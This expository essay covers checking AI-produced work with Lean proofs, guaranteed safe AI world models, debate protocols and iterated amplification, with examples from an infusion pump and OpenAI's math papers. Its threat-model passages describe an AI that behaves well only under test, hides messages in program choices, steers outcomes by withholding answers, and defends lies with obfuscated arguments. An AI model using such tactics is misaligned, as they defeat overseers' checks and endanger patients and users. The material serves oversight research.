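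Anthropic's model Claude, for example, wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, under Breitner's heavy supervision, together with a proof that what the kernel accepts is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A bug in the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, could still make con-leche give wrong results. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two versions go through different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

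Finally, the hospital releases only what the AI proved. The program installed in the pump has to be the one in the theorem, and the hospital is trusting whatever connects the two. If the AI wrote the program in Rust, for example, a tool called Aeneas can translate it into Lean for the proof, but the pump's compiler still has to turn the Rust into machine code correctly. Anything else the AI sent has no proof behind it, so if its installation notes recommend switching off the old pump's alarm first, the engineers should discard them.

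### From the program to the patient

The proof also relies on assumptions about D(t), the amount of drug delivered. The program can only turn a motor and record that it did so. To calculate the dose in milligrams from the motor commands, the engineers have to assume, for example, that one turn of the motor never pushes out more than a certain amount of drug, and that the log is never lost while a patient is connected.

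Suppose L is 10 milligrams and the second assumption is false. The pump delivers 10 milligrams between 2:00 and 2:30. A nurse changes the battery at 2:35, which empties the log, and the pump delivers another 10 milligrams by 3:00. The patient has received twice the limit in an hour, even though the program's proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues build such assumptions into their framework, guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can only prove things about a system's outputs, such as motor commands, but people usually care about the outcome.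 The framework allows an AI built by any method, including one that is impossible to interpret.

The strongest guarantee is a proof by the verifier that the system obeys the specification for every input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof or formalise the bad behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept an estimate of that limit which becomes reliable with more computing time.

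A proof relative to a world model also gives only a probabilistic guarantee if the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system with a perfect proof satisfies its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the pump's model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the program keeps to its limit all year with probability at least 0.999999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 99.1%.

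Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why testing the pump for a very long time is not enough. Testers may miss a serious fault, and finding a hidden trigger can be as hard as breaking a code. A deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Conditions also change. They write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Even if conditions stay the same, a million miles without a failure is weak evidence of such a low rate, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing. It would take three million miles without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%.

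They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Later, with a better theory of engineering, failures fell below 0.4% per decade. This supports theory over trial and error, but it is only a weak argument for formal proof, since bridge builders achieved their record with calculations, generous safety margins and tests of materials. Guaranteed safe AI still needs tests too. Measuring real pumps is the only way to learn how much drug one turn of the motor pushes out. But the tests only have to check a short list of explicit assumptions, rather than everything the software might do.

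A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is less convincing, because an AI could predict the world very well without anyone being able to extract its model in a form people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that more accurate models of human behaviour may be harder to understand.

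They avoid the trade-off by not predicting people. Instead, the world model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. Requirement A already does this, because the inequality must hold for every possible sequence of button presses. This works for the dose limit, because no choice of buttons should cause an overdose, but it works badly for a chatbot's advice, because someone could misuse almost any advice. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, for none, to 7, for a complete account of everything humans might want in every context. The dose limit is at level 3, a handwritten rule for a limited property. A panel of nurses who judge the alarm messages by intuition would be at level 1.

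### OpenAI's 722 papers

A large trial of machine-checked proof took place in mathematics in autumn 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers covering 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI announced Lean versions of many of the proofs in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with more to follow. According to the notes released with the papers, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

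The first issue, the sign error, was found within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 more papers had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

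About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three retracted papers did. This is weak statistical evidence that the method works, because a single error caused all three retractions, and an error striking at random would have had a 55% chance of hitting a paper without Lean code. The better argument is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

Lean code may not prove the result it is meant to prove. In his post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. The first two are whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes it without errors. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other two, which are whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

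Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the second question can't replace the first. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, but its two lines still compile, since Lean checks only that they form a meaningful statement. Someone who saw only that a file called "FermatsLastTheorem" had compiled could easily think that the computer had checked the theorem.

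OpenAI's papers contain a less obvious mismatch. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but it is not the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed that it was. Buzzard's impression is that some of the Lean versions were incomplete when the company decided to publish, and that it released what it had. An overseer following the seven steps would accept Corollary 5.4 and treat the conjecture as still open.

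Even a valid Lean proof of the right theorem does not confirm the argument in the accompanying paper, because the Lean proof may differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues this about another OpenAI result.

For the other 252 results, someone still has to compare the statements. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically run his tests on the collection, though he had no reason to expect failures. Some comparisons are quick. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of one major result, about the zeros of the function in the Riemann hypothesis, takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for cheating.

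Others are much harder to compare. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He says that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong or missing entry would make the theorem false. A proof gives no such evidence that the pump's specification is right, as the dead motor showed.

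If mathematicians had accepted only results with a Lean proof, they would have avoided the three retracted papers but turned away about 400, most of which may well be correct. That is a large loss in mathematics, where a wrong paper does little damage and others can correct it later. A hospital choosing software for a pump should be far more willing to turn away software that may well be correct.

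Accepting a result this way is also different from understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Lacking that understanding is a real loss for a mathematician, but the hospital only needs to know whether to install the program.

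### Many programs satisfy the same specification

The seven steps don't determine which program the AI sends. Suppose the program begins by setting twenty values, and their order doesn't affect how the pump behaves. The proof works for all 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. By choosing one, the AI can hide a 61-bit message, enough for an eight-character password. Anyone who knows the encoding could read the message, and so could another copy of the AI.

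A message hidden in a pump may never reach anyone who can use it. The AI can also choose between valid programs that behave differently. The specification doesn't limit how fast the program drains the battery, so the AI may pick a program that drains it in ten hours or one that drains it in forty minutes. The engineers can add a condition about the battery, but they can't add conditions for everything.

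*Comparator* makes this freedom explicit by letting an overseer leave a definition blank for the AI to fill in. For example, the overseer can ask for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the AI may answer 38 or any other number above 37. The documentation warns that an AI can cheat on many such tasks. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a statement, meant to be "true" or "false", and a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The AI can give the hypothesis as its statement. The kernel accepts the proof because any statement is equivalent to itself, but the overseer doesn't learn whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every filled-in definition, possibly by a person.

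*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post about using a hostile artificial general intelligence kept in a sealed box, proposes removing the AI's choice of which valid answer to give. The overseer asks for the shortest valid answer and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. Only one answer qualifies, so the AI can only give that answer or none.

The hard part is confirming that no shorter answer exists. A written proof of this, like a proof that no group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, might be far too long, so the post uses interactive proofs. The checker first asks whether there is a valid answer of at most a certain length. If the AI says yes, it has to show an example, which the checker tests and then discards. If it says no, it has to convince the checker through a protocol like sum-check. For answers of up to a million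 bits, the checker can find the shortest length with about twenty such questions. It then asks whether an answer of that length begins with 0, and continues one bit at a time until it has the whole answer. Christiano's similar 2010 scheme relied on rewards and punishments, but with interactive proofs an AI that falsely says no almost always fails the check.

The first limit is the work these protocols would demand of the AI beyond solving the problem. The post leaves open how much that would be, and Shamir's prover may need exponential time. An honest AI might know the shortest answer but be unable to prove that it is the shortest.

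The AI can also withhold an answer, and the checker can't distinguish refusal from failure. Suppose the hospital asks for ten different pump designs in turn and builds the first one it gets. The AI can choose the seventh design by staying silent until the seventh request. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests running several AIs and looking for ones that fail on problems they should be able to solve, but this requires a good sense of how hard each problem is. It also suggests deciding in advance which question to ask after each possible response, which works only if people can plan the whole sequence without the AI's help. The AI's response time could carry information too, but this is easier to prevent, because people can set a deadline and release nothing before it.

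The proposal also needs a mathematical definition of what the overseer wants, which the author considers the main obstacle to using it for AI alignment. An incomplete definition is arguably more dangerous under this rule. Without the rule, a well-meaning AI can choose among all the valid programs and may pick one that does what the engineers had in mind. Under the rule, neither a well-meaning nor a hostile AI has that choice, and the shortest program that satisfies the engineers' original inequality never turns the motor on.

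## Settling a claim by debate between two AI systems

Nobody can define a clear alarm message precisely enough for a proof checker, so a person has to judge requirement B. A nurse who reads only one AI's case for a message may miss its flaws. In a debate, a second AI earns a reward for pointing them out.

### The rules of the game

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five parts:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
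2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, who might be the one who said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

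The debaters follow a single line of argument and never list everything that bears on the choice. If Alice switches her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses. The full tree of possible arguments is far too large for the judge to read. One path through it is informative only because each debater would have taken a path that was better for its own side if there had been one.

Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which side to argue, so the game doesn't force anyone to defend a falsehood. A debater wins by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points stand. This rule keeps debates short, but it works less well when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater who presented it overstated that confidence.

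Irving and colleagues designed the game for training. An AI plays against itself many times, and afterwards it can answer questions without a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* keeps using Bob after training, and the overseer accepts Alice's answer as long as Bob finds no flaw in it. That suits an overseer who does not trust Alice, because Bob checks the actual answer she gives.

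### Three assumptions about the players

The debaters have to be about equally strong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them did not notice. To catch an AI that drafts laws like this, the opponent would have to know the law as well as Moses did. Using the same neural network for both sides makes them equal except for who speaks first, and the judge can correct for that by holding a second debate with the order reversed.

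The debaters also have to play well, since the theory describes perfect play, which no real system achieves. Irving and colleagues hope that slightly imperfect debaters would sometimes overlook an argument but would not try to mislead, though they admit they have no solid argument for this. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents this.

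Above all, debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. One reason to expect this is that a lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals.

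The honest player in this game can see where the lie is. Much of the later theory deals with cases where an honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong but can't locate the error.

### A million steps and one check

The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, an honest debater must be able to win using roughly the computation needed to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater's computing power is unlimited. The judge must need much less computation than the honest debater.

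Suppose Alice has run a program of 1,048,576 steps, some of which call for a human judgment, and says the result is "yes". Bob says it is "no". They narrow the disagreement by halving, as in the debate about counting primes. Alice gives the state of the program after 524,288 steps, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and after 20 halvings one step is left. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

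Bob knows which half is wrong because he runs the program too. When a step needs human judgment, he predicts what a person would say. The judge looks only at the intermediate states and the last step. If the judge can also cross-examine separate copies of the debaters, Alice can write out the whole run, Bob can point to one bad step, and the judge can ignore the rest. For a contract written by an AI, a lawyer would read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

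This warm-up assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. Real judgments vary, and a dishonest Alice could exploit this. Irving and colleagues had noticed that if each step of a simulation involves chance, she can choose outcomes that are individually plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result.

The full theorem deals with this by taking the choice away from Alice. At each step she states the probability that a person would say "yes". She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which gives a random number as long as at least one of them picked at random. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for that step is "yes". Bob can stop the process whenever he thinks a probability is wrong, and the judge then asks many people that one question.

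For example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study as clearly flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

The number of people the judge has to ask depends on how much small errors in their answers can affect the final result. If changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ can change the probability of the final result by at most Kδ, this number grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the program. For some programs K is very large. For example, a program might return "yes" only if people say "yes" to all of 1,000 questions. If they do so with probability 0.9999 each time, the result is "yes" about 90% of the time. If the probability is 0.999, this falls to 37%.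 A change of 0.0009 in the probability of each answer therefore changes the probability of the result by about 0.54, so K is at least about 600.

An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, with slightly different constants. But the guarantee is about how fast the required work grows, and the total can still be enormous. With the constants in the written protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million human answers to a single question even if K were 1, because it has to detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

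The method also requires Alice to be able to write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge. An AI may know things in a form that makes this impractical. Suppose it reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each using a shortcut it learned in training, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes 1,000 steps. The complete argument then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with a second oracle, which represents what the AI knows and people don't.

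Alice could write down her own 1,000 steps, let Bob choose a suspicious one, and justify only that one. She would then write 2,000 steps instead of a million, but this works only if Bob knows which step to choose.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

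Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims must be false, but her opponent, Bob, can't tell which.

Alice can defend each claim in the same way. To support "A", she picks another unsettled statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if it is true that B implies A, then A". Splitting both of her original claims gives four, and exactly one of them is false, whether or not A and the other statements are true. After 20 rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 claims, and exactly one is still false. Bob knows that one of them is false, but any claim he challenges will almost certainly be true.

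In the physics debates, dishonest debaters did much the same in ordinary language. They chose a sub-claim that an honest debater might make, that would probably be true if their answer was right, and that had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough repetitions, they could assume a good number of false things. One debater defended the answer "It speeds up" by answering "yes" to two simpler questions, which in turn rested on further questions. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to go through every question in the tree, and at the early forks it was unclear which branch contained it. They could construct such arguments for all the physics problems they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

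Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 questions each when less than half of the tree was filled in. Where the debaters disagreed about a simple claim, the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which is hard for someone who isn't a physicist.

Suppose Alice presents a long argument and Bob says it must contain a mistake, without identifying it. If the judge accepts that objection, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument. But if the judge requires Bob to find the mistake, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. Bob could try to persuade the judge that Alice's argument is suspicious, but his reason may be an intuition from solving hundreds of similar problems that he can't break into steps the judge can check.

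A formal proof isn't vulnerable to this. Its author has to supply every step and the checker verifies each one, so nobody has to guess where the mistake is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. In a debate, she can say that it has no factors in the lower part of the range and none in the upper part. Bob can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but to say which of her claims is false he would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible. In Lean, Alice would have to prove both claims, and she can't, because one of them is false. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than running his test. They expect more trouble from the physics arguments, where Bob has no similar point to make.

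For the checker to be this thorough, somebody has to write the whole proof. Debate was attractive because most of the argument could remain unwritten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with that power. In complexity theory terms, limiting the players to polynomial time reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short written proof that a verifier can check using coin tosses.

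UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before it could support a case that an AI system is safe. In one early attempt at a solution, Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims she can. In the prime number example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This approach does not work in general, because Bob can't always make up a matching question whose answer he knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives counterexamples from cryptography.

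### Letting Bob say how unsure he is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires Bob only to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw himself.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint forecast, which is a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
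4. Alice picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that sub-claim.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly identifies whether his probability is too high or too low. She also earns points if his forecast for the sub-claims is inconsistent with the probability he gave for the claim above them.

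Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob forecasts that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't gain from an inconsistency between the two. His forecast also gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. Because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false, she gains nothing on average.

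The same forecast causes a problem when Alice is honest and all ten sub-claims are true. Alice is sure to gain 0.1 points, but Bob has turned a true conclusion into a false one with an error of only 10% on any sub-claim. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the rewards at each level by a factor ρ, which would have to be 10 for this argument.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are coordinated in the worst possible way. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To make the conclusion false, Bob has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If he spreads these errors evenly, he has to be wrong about each supporting study with probability 25%. The argument is therefore 4-stable, however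 many studies there are.

An honest Alice can count on winning only if she has a stable argument, but Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting work, including some correct answers for which nobody can find a stable enough argument.

The proof shows only that a Bob with modest computing needs exists, and training would have to find him. The proof builds his forecasts by repeatedly looking for a way Alice could tell them from the truth, and then correcting them. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can carry out the procedure. Bob's computing needs also depend on the number of sub-claims, q, because he has to keep track of 2^q combinations. The bound on his work includes the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99.

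Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. This suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. The result holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a few. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

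### Throwing out fragile arguments

In 2026 those three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works for the same stable arguments, and Bob no longer has to forecast anything.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and her answers have to support her claim under that rule.
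2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, more often choosing those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.
4. At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim.

Suppose an AI doing social science says that a certain statistical assumption is justified. People would accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she is wrong about, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one.

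If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she loses the majority if even one of them doesn't. Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper. Under the new rule he doesn't have to find it, because Alice loses once he points out that her argument depends on every one of the 50.

The measure of sensitivity comes from a part of complexity theory that studies how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50, one error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the total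 is 50. If Bob picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false. This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate.

Suppose judging a paper is itself too hard for a person, so the debate has to go down three levels, with 99 sub-claims at each. Bob has to pick a false one every time.

| What Alice says at each level | Sensitivity ρ | Bob catches a lie at least once in | Claims at the bottom of the tree |
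|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and a majority is enough | about 2 | 8 debates | 970,299 |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 64 debates | 970,299 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 debates | 970,299 |
| All 99 support it, and all are needed | 99 | 970,299 debates | 970,299 |

With 66 supporters at each level, Bob catches a lie on average at least once in 4³ = 64 debates, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims. The overseer needs to run the debate 293 times to have a 99% chance of catching the lie. An honest Alice with good enough arguments never loses, so the overseer can reject her answer after a single loss.

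That last point assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If people wrongly answer one in a hundred of the final questions, at random, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The overseer would then have to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would, and her rate of 1 in 100 is uncomfortably close to the liar's 1 in 64.

A claim can also be true even if its argument loses for being too fragile. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice loses with this argument, and she would do no better by denying that there is a majority. The overseer learns only that her argument was too fragile.

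In exchange, the protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same instructions against every Alice, and they work for each question, not just on average. The authors expect this to make training more stable. A liar still has a good chance of getting away with it in a single debate, so the incentive to be honest becomes strong only when the overseer repeats the debate many times.

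### A limit for any protocol that only asks

The same paper proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose the best available argument has sensitivity at least ρ at each of d levels, and every claim at the bottom calls for a different human judgment. Then reaching the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgments turn out to be, requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of those judgments. With ρ = 4 and three levels, being right 90% of the time requires at least 52 judgments. This bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree of claims and has help from an honest Bob.

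The proof resembles the one for the odd-or-even problem, except that it changes a set of answers the checker will probably miss, not just one.

This lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks a person at most one question about a million-step program, because the bound also counts the human judgments that Bob predicts for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob goes through the entire program, and the new protocol doesn't reduce that work. When he halves the program, both halves have to be correct, so the sensitivity at each level is 2, and after 20 levels ρᵈ is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

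The bound applies only when human judgment is a black box, like the oracles in all earlier theory of debate. A protocol that handles more fragile arguments would need an additional assumption, such as a known pattern in people's answers or a limit on what Alice can compute. The authors think it implausible that anyone could adapt Shamir's methods to human judgment.

Mathematical proofs are the most fragile arguments, because one bad step ruins the conclusion, but a computer can check them from beginning to end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate the rest. In a debate about the pump, Alice would have to prove that the dose stays below the limit. Her argument that nurses will understand the alarm would be debated, and it would have to hold even if it contained a few mistakes.

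## Splitting a task into parts that people can judge

In a debate, the AI systems choose which part of an argument a person looks at. In iterated amplification, the person makes that choice by splitting the question into parts. No opponent points out mistakes, so the method works only if people and models can answer the parts correctly and those answers combine into a correct answer to the whole question.

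### The training loop

Suppose the engineers have two drafts of the pump's forty alarm messages and want to know which set nurses will find clearer. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a person would work with copies of a model to answer this.

1. The person picks a sub-question, such as whether a tired nurse could mistake message 12 for message 31.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The person then asks another sub-question, which may depend on the first answer, and so on up to a fixed number.
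3. The person combines the answers into a verdict on the two drafts.
4. The model trains on many such questions and verdicts until it can give similar verdicts on its own.
5. The person starts again with copies of the improved model, which can now answer harder sub-questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person has to ignore it. The model learns to answer questions the person can answer alone, then questions the person can answer with help from the model at that level, and so on. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work.

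Without an external score, the model learns what "clear" means only from the questions the person asks and how the person weighs the answers. If the person never asks about colour-blind nurses, training gives the model no signal that they matter.

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles with known answers. In one of them, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to say where an item ends up after, for example, 13 moves. A short program, used in place of a person, split this question by asking where the item is after six moves, asking where that item is after six more, and looking up the last move in the table. The program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per puzzle, whereas a model that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The model trained by amplification learned the puzzles almost as quickly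 as the one that learned from correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question.

The experiment showed that the loop can be stable even though the target the model learns from keeps changing. It did not test whether people can split real tasks, since the researchers already knew a perfect split for every puzzle.

### A tree of people, and assistants that evaluate

If every round of training worked perfectly, the final model would answer as well as a person who can consult other people, each of whom can consult more people, without limit. Researchers call this ideal HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Each person might have only an hour, but the whole tree of people could put in millions of hours. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, describes HCH as a possible gold standard for a very good answer, though its author is unsure that HCH deserves that status.

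The person's splits only supply training examples, so the trained model doesn't have to work like the tree. It may learn a shortcut that handles the whole question at once. This makes it fast, but leaves no branches for an overseer to follow when checking its answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore adds a step in which the person, with the model's help, repeatedly inspects the model during training.

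*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate another AI's work. Suppose someone wants an AI to write a fantasy novel but has no time to read every draft. One assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters and the prose. The user rates each draft using these reports. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the writing AI is trained to get high predicted ratings. The user has already trained the assistants in the same way on their narrower tasks, and the writing AI could later help evaluate something harder.

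The user doesn't have to know how to write a novel, but does have to think of everything that matters about one. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the AI writing the novel may get its best ratings by copying. An omission is more dangerous here than in plain amplification, because this AI is trained to get high ratings, whereas plain amplification trains a model to imitate verdicts. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could propose the list of things to evaluate and another could look for what is missing. They compare the chain of assistants to a proof by induction, in which each trustworthy assistant helps to produce a trustworthy successor. The comparison holds only if small mistakes don't grow from one assistant to the next, and they leave that question open.

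### Lemmas and sub-questions

Mathematicians also split a hard problem into parts, which they call lemmas. The proof about the pump's dose limit had three, and one of them was that between doses, the total can only fall. As in amplification, it's enough to check each part and that the parts together imply the result.

A lemma has an exact statement, so Lean checks the lemma and the theorem that uses it against the same formula. A sub-question such as "Is 'line blocked' clear?" has no such formula. The helper who answers it may picture a nurse reading the message at a desk, while the person who asked was thinking of a nurse with two other alarms going off. The answer "yes" is then right for the situation the helper pictured but wrong for the one the asker meant, even though both did their jobs properly.

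Ordinary mistakes also add up. Suppose a question splits into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again. The tree has 1,000 questions at the bottom, called leaves. If every leaf has to be right and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the tree is fully correct only about 37% of the time. With 10,000 leaves the chance is less than one in 20,000. A proof in Lean can have millions of steps without this problem, because the kernel checks every one.

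### What voting can repair

The simplest remedy is to ask several copies of the model each question and take the majority answer. With three copies, the answer to a leaf is wrong only if at least two copies get it wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance that all 1,000 leaves are right rises from 37% to 99.7%.

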